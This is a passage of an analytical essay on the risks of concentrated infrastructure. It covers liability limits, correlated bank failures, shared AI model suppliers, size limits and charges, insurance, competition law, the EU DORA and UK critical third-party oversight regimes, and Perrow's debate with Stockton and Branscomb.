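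**Practicing without the central system.** In the early hours of 24 February 2022, Ukraine disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned three-day trial of running alone. Russia invaded a few hours later. Ukraine, together with Moldova, ran isolated from other grids for about three weeks, until it joined the European grid on 16 March. It could do this during an invasion partly because its operators had spent years preparing to separate.

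Drills also reveal dependencies that diagrams don't show. A microgrid may turn out to need a password check on a server in another region, as some of Amazon's customers did in 2025, or gas from a compressor powered by the main grid. For the link in the break-even example, four eight-hour drills a year would cost about $384,000 in lost trade. Operators should run some drills with both the connection and the AI switched off, because people who have only watched software run a grid may not be able to take over from it.

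## Who pays for concentration, and rules that could change it

A company that pays for drills to practice running without the central system keeps only part of the benefit. Most measures to reduce concentration have the same problem. The owner pays for them every year, but much of the benefit goes to other people, who avoid a disaster.

### How owners avoid the full loss

Suppose a company worth $50 million keeps its whole stock of a toxic chemical in one depot, which saves it $2 million a year compared with using several small ones. Each year the depot has a one-in-200 chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage to its neighbours, and small depots would remove nearly all of that danger. The expected damage is $5 million a year, more than twice the saving. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $250,000 a year. Keeping the single depot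 therefore leaves it $1.75 million a year better off on average.

This often happens through bankruptcy. In January 2014 a tank at Freedom Industries, a small company in West Virginia, leaked a coal-washing chemical into a river and contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people. The company filed for bankruptcy eight days later. Tepco was far larger, and Japanese law did not cap its liability for Fukushima, but the government still had to take control of the company in 2012. The official estimate of the disaster's cost has since passed 20 trillion yen. Tepco and its customers would have paid Perrow's "small economic penalty" for dispersing the reactors, but much of the loss from the disaster fell on other people.

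Contracts can have a similar effect. Delta put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let much of the case go ahead. Delta's stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike.

Even an owner who had to pay for all the damage would build large plants where the savings were big enough. But owners also build them where the savings are too small to justify the risk.

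### When the safest choice for each firm is the same choice

Even a firm that carefully limits its own risk can make things worse for everyone. Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2011) wrote that the financial crisis had revealed the "inability and unwillingness" of financial firms to keep the whole system stable. Limited liability helps explain the unwillingness. The clearest account of the inability is a model of banks by Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

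Each bank in the model fails if its losses pass a set threshold. Spreading its money among several assets makes a bank safer, but if all the banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets and fail together.

In a made-up example, two banks can each invest in two assets, and a bank fails if it loses 20% or more of its money. In any year each asset has a 90% chance of keeping its value, an 8% chance of losing 30% and a 2% chance of losing 80%, whatever happens to the other asset. A bank that holds only one asset fails whenever that asset falls, so it has a 10% chance of failing each year. A bank that holds half of each survives if one asset loses 30% and the other keeps its value, because it loses only 15% of its money. It fails if either asset loses 80% or both lose 30%, so its chance of failing is 4.6%. No other split is safer for it, whatever the other bank does.

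| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that exactly one fails | 18% | None |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Both banks will choose the half-and-half split, and a joint failure becomes nearly five times as likely. In this example, society does better with different holdings only if losing both banks costs more than five times as much as losing one. If the cost grew with the square of the number of failures, losing both would cost four times as much, and identical holdings would still be better.

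Beale and colleagues found that the expected cost in their simulations depended mostly on how much risk the banks took and how much their holdings differed. They suggested that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways from one another.

Utilities that buy AI models may face a similar choice. Suppose the best model on the market has a 2% chance each year of a disastrous error, the second best has a 3% chance, and the errors are independent. Two utilities that each want the safest model will both buy the best one, which gives them a 2% chance of failing together. If one of them bought the other model, the chance of a joint failure would fall to 0.06%. That would be better for the public if a joint failure did more than about two and a half times as much harm as a single one. But the utility that switched would face a higher risk itself and would have to explain to its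 regulator why it had bought the worse product.

### Five instruments

Governments can try to correct these incentives in several ways, which differ mostly in what they act on.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Main cost | How firms get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on size | The most that one site or firm may hold | Lost economies of scale, even where the danger is small | Stay just under the limit, or win an exemption |
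| Charge that rises with size | The profit from growing | Someone has to estimate the harm | Shrink on the day of measurement |
| Liability and insurance | Who pays after a disaster | Premiums and long court cases | Bankruptcy, contract caps, subsidised cover |
| Competition law | Ownership and market share | Years of litigation, and some lost scale | Separate firms use the same supplier |
| Oversight of shared suppliers | How a supplier manages its risks | Supervisors' and suppliers' staff time | Stay off the list, or comply only on paper |

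**Limits on size** are the closest to what Perrow wanted, and they work even if nobody knows the probability of a disaster. But they are hard to keep to in a crisis. Since 1994, American law has stopped a bank from buying another if together they would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank, was already above that share in May 2023, but it was the most convenient buyer for First Republic, and the law allowed the purchase because it exempts failing banks.

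**A charge** lets a firm stay large if the savings from doing so exceed the charge. In the earlier example, where damage grows with the square of the stock, a charge equal to the expected damage would be $1 million a year for one big store and $100,000 in total for ten small ones. The owner would divide the stock if that cost less than $900,000 a year, and would otherwise pay the higher charge. But if one accident in ten struck all the stores at once, a charge calculated store by store would miss nearly half of the expected damage. The charge would have to cover everything that one fault can reach, as the Texas ceiling on lost data-centre load does.

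In the best-known example, the world's most systemically important banks have to fund themselves with extra capital, usually between 1% and 3.5% of risk-weighted assets, depending on their size and how hard they would be to replace. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that banks trimmed their activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them.

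**Liability and insurance** don't require a central authority to estimate the right size, because insurers risk their own money. Perrow suggested in Communications of the ACM that "realistic, unsubsidized insurance" would shrink Miami. Florida's experience suggests that voters resist such prices. As private insurers raised premiums or left the state, homeowners moved to Citizens, the state-backed insurer, which had about 1.4 million policies at its peak in 2023.

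Insurers also dislike losses that strike many customers at once, which are the losses that matter most here. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that badly impair a country's ability to function. Insurers can also share mistakes. *A simulation of the insurance industry* found more defaults and lower profits when insurers all relied on a few approved risk models than when they used a wider variety. The study links this uniformity to European rules that require insurers to use certified models, so rules meant to make each firm safer can also make firms more alike.

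**Competition law** helps most when rivals run different systems. In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance network and blocked calls for about nine hours, because all of its switches ran the same program. Customers could still get through by dialling the code for a rival such as MCI or Sprint. They had that choice partly because of an antitrust case the government began in 1974 and settled in 1982. Such cases are slow and uncertain. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, and an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Even a successful break-up would do little to reduce dependence on a shared supplier if all the new companies kept buying from it.

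### European and British oversight of shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising the suppliers themselves. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The registers partly address the inability problem, because a regulator with every firm's register can count how many firms depend on the same cloud provider, which no single bank can do.

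European authorities can designate a supplier as critical after considering how much the financial system relies on it and whether firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. A lead overseer can inspect each company, demand information from it and recommend changes.

Britain's regime for "critical third parties" works similarly. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated firms, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. They bound no one until July 2026, when the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third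 parties*). The Treasury expects the number of designated firms to stay small.

No specialist AI developer is on either list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought such companies would probably qualify in future, but gave no date. Marc Andries, who helps direct the European oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. They may expect banks to see a supervised supplier as safer, which could make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

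The gap already matters because British financial firms use AI from outside suppliers in 53% of their most important systems, according to a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell access to AI models, are designated. But a bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud relies on a model whose developer is not. A British parliamentary committee has said that the government may need to designate particular AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

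A-Team Insight points out that the first European list also omitted Cloudflare, which had two conspicuous outages in late 2025, and CrowdStrike. Designation covers only part of the problem, because outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures that firms reported under DORA (figures summarised in Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

Neither regime can order a supplier to break itself up or cap its share of the market. DORA's preamble rejects rigid caps because they might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but if a supplier declines a recommendation, the overseer can only publicise that. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier.

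British regulators can make and enforce rules for designated suppliers. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, this oversight covers only the services that the financial system relies on. The regulators also have a broadly worded power to issue directions, and can ultimately bar a supplier from serving financial firms. They might use a direction to require better separation inside a service, for example between the copies of a program like the one that failed at Amazon. That would be a useful way to reduce concentration, but nobody has tested whether the power extends that far.

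In both systems, then, the strongest sanction is to send a supplier's customers elsewhere. This threat is believable against a small supplier, but it weakens as the market becomes more concentrated. It is much less believable against Amazon or Microsoft, because thousands of firms would have to move at once and would have few places to go.

DORA also charges each designated supplier a supervision fee based on its turnover, and British regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own supervision costs, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports. These fees cover the cost of supervision, not the damage a failure would cause, so they give a supplier hardly any reason to be smaller.

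These regimes cover finance, so they don't apply to an electricity company's AI supplier. A British bill introduced in November 2025 included a similar power to designate critical suppliers in sectors such as energy and water.

### Perrow, Stockton and Branscomb on the politics

Perrow doubted that the United States would pass strong laws of this kind. He argued that members of Congress need large sums for advertising, and that industry supplies much of the money and gets weak regulation in return. He therefore thought that public funding of campaigns, or at least serious limits on spending, was probably the most important reform for reducing vulnerability.

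Stockton replied in 2007 that Congress was already acting without any such reform. The Department of Homeland Security had claimed the power to override state chemical rules stricter than its own. That summer both houses voted to take the power away, against the wishes of the chemical industry and the Bush administration. Stockton hypothesized that Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey had won by presenting it as a national security issue, though he granted that the Democrats' victory in the 2006 elections was part of the explanation.

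The physicist Lewis Branscomb raised a different objection in *Risky business*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Perrow wanted a stronger, more centralised regulator in charge of smaller, more dispersed firms. Branscomb called this a "pipe dream" and thought Perrow was realistic enough to know it. He added that if executives, organisations and regulators were as unreliable as Perrow claimed, shrinking the targets would be unachievable too. He thought threats to restructure whole industries would only make firms less willing to cooperate. He preferred to build trust, so that government would share what it knew about threats and firms would share their weaknesses. He did not expect the market alone to make firms resilient, because a firm that pays for resilience needs some assurance that its competitors will pay as well.

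Stockton was right about the vote, and the provision became law in December 2007. States kept the right to set stricter rules, but the federal security programme could not require sites to keep smaller stocks, because Congress had barred the department from rejecting a site's plan for lacking any particular measure. The programme still gave owners a reason to cut their stocks, because a site that held less could avoid some or all of the requirements. The department later told Congress that more than 3,000 sites had reduced, removed or altered their stocks. The programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023 after a single senator blocked a renewal bill that the House had passed 409 to 1.

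Presenting a danger as a security threat also affects which remedies seem natural. It leads to fences, guards and bans on foreign suppliers, as with Lithuania's rule on Chinese access to solar sites. It is much less likely to lead lawmakers to ask whether a domestic company has grown too large.

Perrow's pessimism fits the American record fairly well, although he claimed that reforms would be compromised, not that none would pass. Since 2017, the federal government has adopted, repealed and reinstated a requirement to analyse safer chemical processes, and that requirement is under threat again. In banking, Congress responded to the 2008 crisis with stricter supervision for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. After lobbying by mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets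 when it failed in March 2023, and the government protected all of its depositors because it feared the failure would spread. Bad management and slow supervisors also contributed to the failure, so the higher threshold was at most one cause.

Branscomb was the best guide to what governments would manage to pass. The British Treasury consulted suppliers before designating them, and the designated companies publicly welcomed the regime or promised to comply. But the regime doesn't threaten their size, so they had little to oppose. On the grid, cooperation has worked better as a first step than as a substitute for rules. NERC first issued advice on data centres, and binding standards followed when the advice proved too weak. Relying on the largest firms for expertise is also risky. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports the concern that this could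 increase their influence over how the EU applies its AI rules.

Europe is a problem for Perrow's explanation. Private campaign money generally matters less there than in the United States, and he credited Europe with stronger regulation. Yet European lawmakers considered the concentration of technology suppliers and chose not to cap it. Lobbying may have played a part, but they also chose this because banks save money by using the big cloud providers and don't want to give that up. Campaign reform might remove some obstacles to smaller targets, but voters and customers would still have to accept the cost.
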